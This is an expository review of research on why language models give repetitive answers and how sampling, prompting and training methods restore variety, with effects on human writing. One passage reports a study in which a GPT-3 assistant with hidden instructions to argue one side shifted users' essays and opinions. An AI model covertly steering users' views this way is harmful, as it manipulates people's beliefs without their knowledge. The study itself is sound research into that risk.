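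Truncation doesn't fully solve the problem because good tokens don't always rank above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sampling More, Getting Less* by adding different next tokens to an unfinished text, having the model complete each version, and asking another model whether the result made sense. Acceptable tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones, so every cut-off either excluded good tokens or let in bad ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

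They then tried a filter that kept only the tokens already judged acceptable, and used it for two steps of each answer. The mean embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for the best top-p setting. The scores varied a lot between prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The filter is impractical because it requires completing and judging a text for every candidate token, but the result suggests that truncation discarded good alternatives.

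When the valid answers form a short closed list, a model can rank the valid tokens correctly even if the sampling rule puts the cut-off in the wrong place. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 model for a random US state, it ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A sampling rule given only the number of valid tokens at each step produced answers that were all valid and evenly spread. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because none of them sets its cut-off by where the valid tokens end.

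*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses the cut-off before applying the temperature, so a higher temperature cannot let in more tokens. The rule sorts the scores, divides each drop between neighbouring scores by its position in the ranking, and cuts at the largest result. This kept answers to mathematics problems coherent even at a temperature of 10. But it would not help the neglected tokens in the table above. The score drops by 4.5 after the most likely token and by 9.2 after the tenth. Dividing by position gives 4.5 and 0.92, so the rule would keep only the most likely token.

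Truncation mainly helps when a high temperature has damaged the text. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, September 2026) compared 13 open models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice test, because more of their answers ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. The other seven lost at most 10 points.

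For models whose accuracy stayed stable, no truncation method beat plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, roughly where most defaults lie. For the fragile models at 1.3, every method helped, and the best restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. With only 50 questions per test, La Rosa could not rule out gains of up to 9 points at normal temperatures. The tests also used questions with one right answer, so they do not show how many uncommon good answers truncation removes.

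### Verbalized sampling

Changing the prompt avoids these problems, and it also works with models whose temperature users cannot set. The best-known method is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias. It has three steps:

1. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, and a probability for each.
2. The model writes the answers and the probabilities as ordinary text.
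3. A program or the user draws one answer from the list, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances.

Asking only for answers with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.01, made the answers even more varied. The rationale is that when a fine-tuned model is asked for a distribution of jokes, its most likely reply should be a range of jokes closer to what it learned in pretraining.

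Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1. For each writing prompt, they compared 30 answers from each method. The table gives the mean embedding distance between answers, multiplied by 100, and people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how much pairs of answers differed.

| Task | Distance: one answer per request | Distance: list | Distance: list with probabilities | Rating: one answer per request | Rating: list | Rating: list with probabilities |
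|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling increased the distance by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 59 to 89% of that gain. People's ratings of jokes were consistent with this, but in their ratings of stories, a plain list made almost no difference and adding probabilities made a clear one. The request for probabilities therefore seems to matter more for longer texts. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and having the model reason first largely prevented the loss.

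Zhang and colleagues also report that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. A diversity score only measures how different the answers are from one another, so the method may not have recovered two thirds of the base model's particular ideas.

Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain instruction to list all the answers, or worse. *Synonymix* (2026) used the method to generate life stories for imaginary people, after a model kept mentioning fluorescent lamps and kitchen floors. The facts of the stories varied, but even those the model labelled improbable had much the same stylistic habits.

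### What the stated probabilities mean

The stated probabilities are a poor guide to what the model would write if asked for a single answer. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, the five coffee jokes have stated probabilities between 0.07 and 0.18, but the list doesn't include the police-report joke that the model told every time it was asked for a single joke. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the same mismatch in a Llama 3.3 model asked to name a destination for flights from Indianapolis. At a low temperature, the model named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 separate requests, but the distribution it wrote down covered many airports. The mismatch was nearly as large at a temperature of 1.

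The stated probabilities do not always match outside references either. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the response to a request for a US state gives California a probability of 0.25 and Alaska 0.17. An even spread would give each state 0.02, and Alaska has about 0.2% of the country's population. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), an appendix to the verbalized sampling paper compares stated probabilities with how often answers occur in text, for closed sets such as countries and programming languages. Jokes and stories have no such frequencies.

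Stated distributions do better as estimates of what people think. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, first told GPT-4o to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It output A in all 200 tries. Across five such targets, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when the model gave separate answers and 0.03 when it wrote out the distribution. This is an easy test of description because the model only had to repeat the proportions it was given.

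Survey questions are harder. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how Americans had answered 100 questions from the Pew Research Center. Its estimates were an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered each question as 100 different people. Pew publishes its results, so the model may have seen some of them in training. But even on the 25 questions with the worst estimates, estimating the distribution was more accurate than answering as individuals, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), stated distributions also tended to match human behaviour better than repeated sampling did across nine tasks.

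### Lists, instructions and personas

Asking a model for a list can produce more valid answers when the correct ones are few and well known. Liu and colleagues had 18 open models list as many answers as they could to simple questions, such as naming a country in North America, and the best model found 96.9% of the correct answers. Long lists eventually repeat answers. In a translation test in *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a second attempt in the same conversation almost never repeated the first, while about 90% of second attempts in separate conversations did. In later rounds, however, the single conversation produced more repeats than separate ones.

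Responses to separate requests can also become more varied if each request tells the model to avoid the obvious. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects. When they added an instruction to make the response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task, the mean embedding distance rose by 0.04 to 0.06. Automatic quality scores also rose, and token use increased by only about 10%.

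A better method was to have the model first propose five broad directions, then write 30 answers for each. Combining this with the instruction to stand out gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost. Both methods seem to add acceptable ideas as well as new wording, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not compare the ideas with human ones.

Giving a model personas can make its ideas about as varied overall as people's, as it did for GPT-4o's fitness products, but it also makes each list narrower. Deng and colleagues found that the lists narrow less if the model first writes short titles, then revises them to be more different, and only then describes the products. Personas and revision together produced more varied ideas than people did. Different wording alone could not explain this result, because the researchers compared product categories. Embeddings would have been less reliable, because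 they give a similarity of 0.71 to a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, but only 0.37 to two human suggestions to eat more fruit. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) adds that choosing a more varied set of personas also helps when the prompt already asks for creativity.

Personas recover human opinions less well. When Jang and colleagues put the same survey question to the same persona 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs got the same answer every time. Giving the personas the same demographics as Pew's respondents did not help. Randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt reduced the distance between the simulated and real results from 0.46 to 0.36. Differences between Democrats and Republicans also became more realistic, so the added variety was not just noise. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost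 no effect.

### Random seeds in the prompt

Models are bad at making random choices. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of tries. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) works around this by having the model write a random string first and calculate its choice from that. For example, the characters in "kT9" have the codes 107, 84 and 57, which add up to 248. To choose A 70% of the time, the model could take the last digit of the total and answer A for 0 to 6 and B for 7 to 9. Here the digit is 8, so the answer is B.

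The calculation works even if the model prefers some characters, because the characters' biases tend to cancel out. Misaki and Akiba prove that if the characters are independent, each one multiplies the error by 2d, where d is the total variation distance between that character's distribution and an even spread over the possible remainders. If d is 0.25, each character halves the error, and 20 characters reduce it about a millionfold. In tests of five models on uneven targets, the method reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers and the target by 70 to 99%.

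This result seems to contradict Jang and colleagues' finding that working through a sampling procedure step by step hardly helped GPT-4o. The most likely reason for the difference is that their procedure relied on a single random number from the model, which carried the model's full bias, whereas a long string combines many weaker biases.

A seed contains no information about which answers are good or how common they are among people. When the options are listed, it can only correct how often each is chosen, which a random number generator does more reliably. For open-ended requests, Misaki and Akiba report that using a seed made answers more varied than rewording the prompt or raising the temperature did, without lowering their quality.

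### Pooling and mixing models

Using several models helps only if they contribute different good answers. Liu and colleagues scored sets of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. On requests from real chatbot conversations, the best single model scored 23.8%, and taking half the answers from each of the two best models raised this to 25.6%. On hand-picked questions, the same approach lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%.

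Choosing the best of the 18 models for each real request would have scored 33.0%, but identifying it would require trying them all. A small program trained to predict the best model scored 26.3%. Pooling therefore adds some valid answers, though the quality scores came from a reward model that may undervalue unusual answers.

Another approach is to draw many answers from one model and keep a varied subset. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) chooses whole sets at once. For two answers with qualities a and b and a cosine similarity of s, the chance of choosing the pair is proportional to:

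a × b × (1 − s²)

If the qualities are equal, a pair of texts with a similarity of 0.2 is about five times as likely to be chosen as a pair with a similarity of 0.9. A text's quality is the probability of the whole text raised to the power of 1/T. Ordinary temperature instead changes each token's probability separately, without accounting for how the rest of the text will turn out.

On ambiguous questions about databases, the method gave a better balance between finding valid interpretations and avoiding invalid ones. On school mathematics problems, it made the solutions more varied but solved about the same number of problems. The method cannot select an answer that is missing from the original pool.

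Combining a fine-tuned model with a base model can produce ideas that the fine-tuned model rarely samples. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* compares two versions of Llama 3. Ten answers from the base model fell into an average of 8.1 groups by meaning, compared with 2.6 for the fine-tuned model. However, a reward model gave the base model's answers an average quality score of 1.3, compared with 7.6 for the fine-tuned model's.

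BACo switches between a base model and a fine-tuned model as it generates text. In its best version, the fine-tuned model handles punctuation and formatting, and the base model chooses the next word wherever it is uncertain (its top token has a probability below some threshold). The base model contributes most near the start of an answer, where a different word can change the subject.

Four expert raters found BACo's answers more varied than the fine-tuned model's for 79% of prompts in one test and 64% in another, and rated their quality higher in both. Switching between the base and fine-tuned models at random mostly varied the wording, and mixing two fine-tuned models added very little variety. BACo also outperformed rewording the prompt and asking for answers one after another, but the comparison did not include verbalized sampling. BACo requires access to a base model, which the developers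 of most leading commercial models do not offer.

### Whether the lost variety can be recovered

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models retain much of their variety and that the right prompt is enough to bring it out. Verbalized sampling increased variety after supervised fine-tuning, after RLHF and after RLVR. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict human answers, provides some support. The next-token probabilities of base models matched human answers reasonably well, while those of fine-tuned models often matched them very badly. But when the fine-tuned models wrote out a distribution instead, they all did much better.

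Other researchers think much of the variety is lost in training. Springer and colleagues tried three ways of getting stories from fine-tuned models: asking for one story at a time, having the models brainstorm before writing, and asking for several different stories at once. With every method, the stories were much less varied than the base models' stories. Karouzos and colleagues also attribute the loss to the model's weights, based on their test of Olmo 3 without reasoning.

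Jang and colleagues calculated how fine-tuning had changed the weights of a Qwen2.5 model, then added different amounts of that change to the base model while keeping the prompt the same. The average distance between the model's outputs and a stated target distribution was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 1.25 times as much. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of fine-tuning, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Fine-tuning therefore damaged the models' ability to vary their answers across separate responses, even though fine-tuned models can still describe a distribution.

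Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Verbalized sampling puts several answers in one reply, where the model can avoid repeating itself. That helps a person who wants five ideas, but not a hundred people who each ask for one. Zhang and colleagues measured variety using distances between embeddings, which partly reflect wording, while Springer and colleagues compared features such as a story's location and genre. The two sides could also interpret the same result differently, since a method that recovers two thirds of a base model's diversity still leaves a third missing.

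A more direct test would be to list the ideas in a base model's answers and count how many the fine-tuned model can produce with each prompt.

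## Correcting skews in training

Developers can also correct a skew in the model itself by changing the training examples, the rewards or the training objective. Each correction moves the model's outputs towards a reference distribution, and the right distribution depends on the task. It should be uniform for simulated rolls of a fair die, for example, but should match the distribution of real voters' answers for a simulated poll.

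### Varied example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model does best by matching the proportions in its examples, so the most direct correction is to supply examples in the right proportions. This takes many answers to the same prompt, which most fine-tuning sets lack but opinion surveys have. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a study from September, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

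collision probability = sum of p²

collision ratio = model's collision probability / people's collision probability

The ratio is above 1 when the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and below 1 when its answers are too varied. In the bypass poll, with shares of 70, 20 and 10%, the probability that two residents agree is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. A model that gave the same answers 90, 5 and 5% of the time would have a collision probability of 0.815 and a ratio of 1.5.

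Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's ratio stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that started closest to 1, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

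On coding problems, two of the same four models started out too repetitive and two too varied compared with Python programs that people had submitted, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four ratios closer to 1.

The study also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence were 0.01 for the bypass question, the model's collision probability would have to be between 0.44 and 0.64. A small gap does not imply a small divergence, because a model can have a ratio of 1 and still favor different opinions than humans do.

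Human answers are the right reference for a simulated survey but a weaker one for a coding assistant, since clumsy code isn't worth copying just because many people write it.

Whether the title's claim holds also depends on the data. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues, more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied because the examples were narrower than the pretraining text. A broader mix of teachers doesn't guarantee variety either. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the Olmo 3 line that had such a mix still lost about two thirds of the base model's variety.

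Springer and colleagues' remedy tries to match the distribution of the pretraining text instead. During pretraining, they pair documents with annotations describing their content, so the model learns how common each kind of content is. Fine-tuning then has to preserve the distribution of annotations while changing how the model responds. This suits stories, but it would also preserve any skew in what people publish.

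### Preference pairs chosen for rarity

Preference training usually contrasts the best answer in a pool with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, propose a method called DivPO that considers rarity too:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold separates a high-scoring group from a low-scoring one.
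3. The most unusual answer in the high group becomes the preferred answer, and the most common one in the low group becomes the rejected answer.

Training then proceeds as in ordinary DPO. In one test, a Llama 3.1 model had to generate random people, and before DivPO training it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. With DivPO, the average variety of names, birthplaces and occupations was up to 30% higher than with the original model and up to 46% higher than with a version of DPO that generates new answers during training.

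All valid descriptions earned the same reward in this test, so DivPO often rejected good answers for being common. That flattens the model's distribution, which helps a novelist who needs characters but would be a mistake in a simulation of a real town, where some names are more common than others.

DivPO also cannot select an answer that isn't in the pool. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) adds answers from the base model, has the assistant rewrite them, and filters the results for safety and instruction-following.

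### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

Reward training with a KL penalty leaves equally good answers in their old proportions, even at its optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues fix this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). A developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and the program picks an anchor, the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. Every good answer then gets a new reward:

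new reward = R(anchor) + β × log(P_ref(anchor) / P_ref(answer))

Suppose "robin" has a reference probability of 0.4 and "kiwi" 0.1, both have a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. "Robin" is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. The reward for "kiwi" rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 4, or about 1.139. At the optimum, their probabilities are proportional to 0.4 × e^10 and 0.1 × e^11.39, which makes the two birds equally likely.

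In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

On open-ended questions, the better version of MARA raised the number of distinct answers from the starting model's 4.0 to 4.6, and a reward model not used in training scored its answers higher than those from ordinary training. But the embedding-based diversity score fell from 0.220 to 0.193, the same score as with GRPO.

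MARA's target distribution gives every answer above the threshold the same probability, however good the answer is. Ideas with more acceptable wordings are therefore more likely overall. An idea with a thousand acceptable wordings would be a hundred times as likely as one with ten. MARA is therefore best suited to short answers that a program can check, and less suited to essays.

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, targets the feedback loop in which common answers receive larger updates:

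scaled reward = reward / P(answer)

With the same probabilities, the reward becomes 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for "robin" and 1 / 0.1 = 10 for "kiwi". "Robin" comes up four times as often but receives a quarter of the reward each time, so being more common gives it no advantage. Without a KL penalty, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward.

The table shows how each method's target would divide probability between two answers, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1.

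| Distribution | Common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 87% | 13% |
| Optimum with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 35% | 65% |
| MARA, both answers above the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43% | 57% |

Probabilities proportional to reward are a reasonable target when wrong answers get no reward, but they can be a poor one when a reward model gives partial credit. If ten good answers each got a reward of 1 and a thousand poor ones each got 0.1, the poor answers would together have 91% of the probability.

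Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles whose valid solutions are all known. With the same number of samples, their models found 44% of the valid causal graphs, compared with 16% after ordinary GRPO. The figures were 90% and 32% for three-dimensional structures, and 61% and 10% for logical programs. These figures measure coverage of the valid solutions, so they do not show whether the proportion of samples that were valid changed.

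In practice, the program estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in a small group of samples. Groups of four were too small, and with them the method recovered only 18% of the causal graphs. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. If it compared the exact text of essays, every essay in a group would be unique and get the same scaling, so the scaling would have no effect.

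### Rewards for variety within a group

A classifier can make that comparison for ordinary text. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* presents DARLING, which multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so DARLING multiplies its score by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores.

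The table shows results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The win rate comes from a test of general requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING improved quality without the usual loss of variety. When asked four times for one shop that sells leather wallets, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" every time. After training with DARLING, its answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. On a set of hard prompts, however, the smaller model's win rate was 31.1% after DARLING and 33.9% after GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

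Much of the gain came from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division can make a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers count as much as a gap of 0.7. With the division, the same diversity reward produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING succeeded on 26.9% of single attempts, compared with 23.4% when trained with GRPO. Within 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% of problems, compared with 53.4% for GRPO and 50.2% for the base model. DARLING therefore improved single attempts without reducing success on rarely solved problems, at least on average.

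DARLING favours an even spread over the meanings its classifier can tell apart, adjusted for quality, with no outside reference distribution. This is risky for questions with one right answer if the quality score gives wrong answers partial credit. Suppose seven of eight answers name Paris as the capital of France and score 1, while one names Lyon and scores 0.3. Each Paris answer differs from only one of the seven others, so its reward falls to 0.14, less than half the Lyon answer's 0.3.

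*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that guards against this problem in two ways. An answer earns a diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. The model also learns to vary its answers only when the system prompt assigns it a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", and should otherwise answer as usual.

With roles, 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original Qwen3 model. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points. The paper also reports large gains in embedding distance, but these are weaker evidence because the training reward was itself an embedding distance.

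*Creative Priming* (2026) also multiplies quality by variety, with an optional third factor that favors answers far from the reference model's. This factor may lead to new ideas, but it doesn't ensure that they are ideas people would have.

### Other divergences and distribution matching

The standard KL penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, so it barely registers a solution that the model has stopped writing. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead:

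forward KL = average over reference answers of log(P_ref(answer) / P(answer))

If the trained model gives one of those answers a probability near zero, the penalty becomes very large. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this in *The Choice of Divergence* to make models rehearse. Before training, they saved correct answers to problems the original model already solved reliably. They then trained with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty on these answers and no penalty on the harder problems.

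The table gives the percentage of database queries that a Llama 3.1 model wrote correctly. Bird resembles the training problems, while Spider covers different databases.

| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Standard KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
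| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon, rehearsing all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Forward KL did no better than the standard penalty on Bird, but it did better on Spider, where the model had more to forget. Rehearsing every problem gave the best results over 16 attempts, but it lowered single-attempt accuracy on Bird by about five points, leaving the model less accurate than one trained with plain GRPO.

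These gains are consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' proof that forward KL leaves equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Rehearsal pushes the model toward its original distribution, so it can slow the loss of solutions during training. This is good for keeping skills, but it also preserves any skew the original model had.

Distribution matching sets a new target for each group of samples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a term to GRPO that penalises the squared difference between two sets of shares:

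target share = exp(reward / α) / sum of exp(reward / α) over the group

model's share = exp(average log probability per token) / sum of the same over the group

The method is distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO). With α at 1, the target shares for a pair of answers would be 73% for a correct one with a reward of 1 and 27% for a wrong one with a reward of 0. Matching the target alone would therefore leave many errors, which the GRPO term has to reduce.

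Averaging over tokens also weakens the match. If two 100-token answers have average log probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3 per token, the model would write the first about 22,000 times as often as the second, yet their shares in the formula are 52% and 48%. For long answers, a strong enough matching term therefore need not make the model sample in proportion to exp(reward / α), although the paper states that it does.

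DMPO improved results on hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The score measures a solution's quality relative to one from a conventional solver, and invalid solutions score zero. DMPO averaged 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 42.5% to 44.5%. But after training on visual versions of the optimisation problems, the DMPO model scored 35.4% on one mathematics test with images, compared with 39.5% for GRPO.

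Better solutions suggest that the model searched more widely during training, but they are indirect evidence of variety. The DMPO model's entropy was lower than the GRPO model's, which the paper interprets as "structured diversity". Counting the different valid ways each model solved the same problem would have tested variety more directly. An even spread across solutions would also be the wrong target for a user who wants only the shortest one.

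### Emotional arcs and story openings

Most of these methods use wording, embeddings or a classifier to decide whether answers differ, but stories can differ on all three measures and still follow the same pattern. This is how the stories in *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* could converge on similar openings and emotional arcs (the rise and fall of a story's mood) despite training meant to preserve diversity.

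For example, ten stories could have different settings, such as a lighthouse, a bakery and a space station, yet all open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance. They would probably score as varied on an embedding measure because their subjects differ. A diversity reward based on that measure would not change the endings.

The paper tentatively attributes the problem to training that exploits and amplifies implicit preferences in the reward. If raters slightly prefer consoling endings, a model can earn a high quality score by always writing one, and a high diversity score by changing the setting each time. A reward could target emotional arcs directly, but someone would have to notice that pattern first, and the same is true of any other pattern that emerges.

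Asking models for different stories does not remove the similarity either. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), models took turns writing stories. Each was given all the earlier stories and told to make its own as different as possible. Their stories were still much more similar to one another than to human stories.

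## Effects on human writing and on later models

A chatbot's narrow range of outputs does not necessarily narrow the writing of people who use it, because they can ignore its suggestions. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most studies compare text written by models alone with text written by people alone, which leaves open whether using a model narrows people's writing. Experiments in which people write with a model's help test this directly.

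### Stories written with a model's ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) by 9.0%. Writers who scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most.

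The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between a story and the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Scores among people writing alone spanned 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Later papers sometimes describe them as increases of 10.7% and 8.9% in similarity itself, which overstates a small effect.

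A writer can benefit from a model's idea that is new to them, but the group loses variety when many writers get much the same idea. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested this explanation. They ran a prompt from Doshi and Hauser's experiment 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91 out of 100. When a model wrote plots as ten different characters, the similarity between characters' plots was 83. People who received these plots wrote stories that were not significantly more alike than stories by people working alone. But with only 97 writers, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Doshi and Hauser's.

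*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that, on average across experiments, AI help raised individual creativity by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86. The diversity figure comes from only six results, covering 1,017 people.

Reading model-written ideas can also make people's own ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), more than 800 people read example ideas and then suggested unusual uses for objects such as a tyre. People who saw many ChatGPT examples produced a more varied set of ideas than people who saw only human ones, but the ideas were no more creative. Seeing a few ChatGPT examples made no difference.

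The comparison group may explain the result. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, whereas everyone in this experiment read examples. The human examples came from earlier participants in the same group, so ideas could spread within the group, while ChatGPT's examples came from outside it. Whether a model narrows people's ideas therefore depends partly on what they would otherwise have read.

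### Ideas and wording

Dong and Yakura (2026) studied help with ideas separately from help with wording in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class, each with a short explanation. One group worked alone, another received metaphors and explanations from GPT-4o, and a third wrote its own metaphors before receiving suggested explanations. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the rest of its group.

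| Writers | No AI | AI metaphors and explanations | AI explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike only when the model supplied them, as might be expected, since people who got help with wording had already written each metaphor when the suggestions appeared. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, responses in both AI groups were more alike than those in the group without AI. Help with wording therefore made the expression of ideas more uniform, but not the ideas themselves.

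Planning a text alone before writing it with a model does not fully prevent convergence. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 200 people spent up to five minutes planning a story alone, and half of them then wrote it with GPT-5 mini. In the other, 400 people wrote a product pitch for a camera, half of them with the model. The assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unassisted ones in 19 of 28 embedding comparisons. Most people with access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft.

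Editing removed much of the similarity among the model's drafts. The first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the assisted writers' final texts were. The final stories no longer differed clearly from unaided writing on word-based measures, but they still did on most embedding measures. The writers had changed the wording more thoroughly than the narrative or style.

Jo and Raghavan also paid some participants for originality and others for technical quality. Among people who wrote pitches with AI, rewarding originality increased variety on six of seven embedding measures, although not to the level of unaided writing. The story experiment showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. Writers paid for originality kept using the model but copied less of its text. A newspaper that rewards distinctive columns might therefore lose less variety than an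 office that rewards competent reports.

### Opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested whether suggestions change what people argue and believe. It asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others saw continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

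In a survey after the task, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Convenience explains only part of the effect on the posts, since people took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and the effect persisted among those who took longer to write. The survey came too soon to show whether the change in opinion lasted.

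In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for individual topics in 1,291 writing sessions with a similar assistant. When a person had seen a suggestion about a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in their essay were 3.97 times as high, and the odds of it appearing in text they wrote without accepting a suggestion were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the person was writing. Someone already writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying.

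Comparing the randomly assigned assistants is more reliable. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. In interviews, some writers said they took up topics they would not have thought of, and others said they wrote about a suggested topic to disagree with it.

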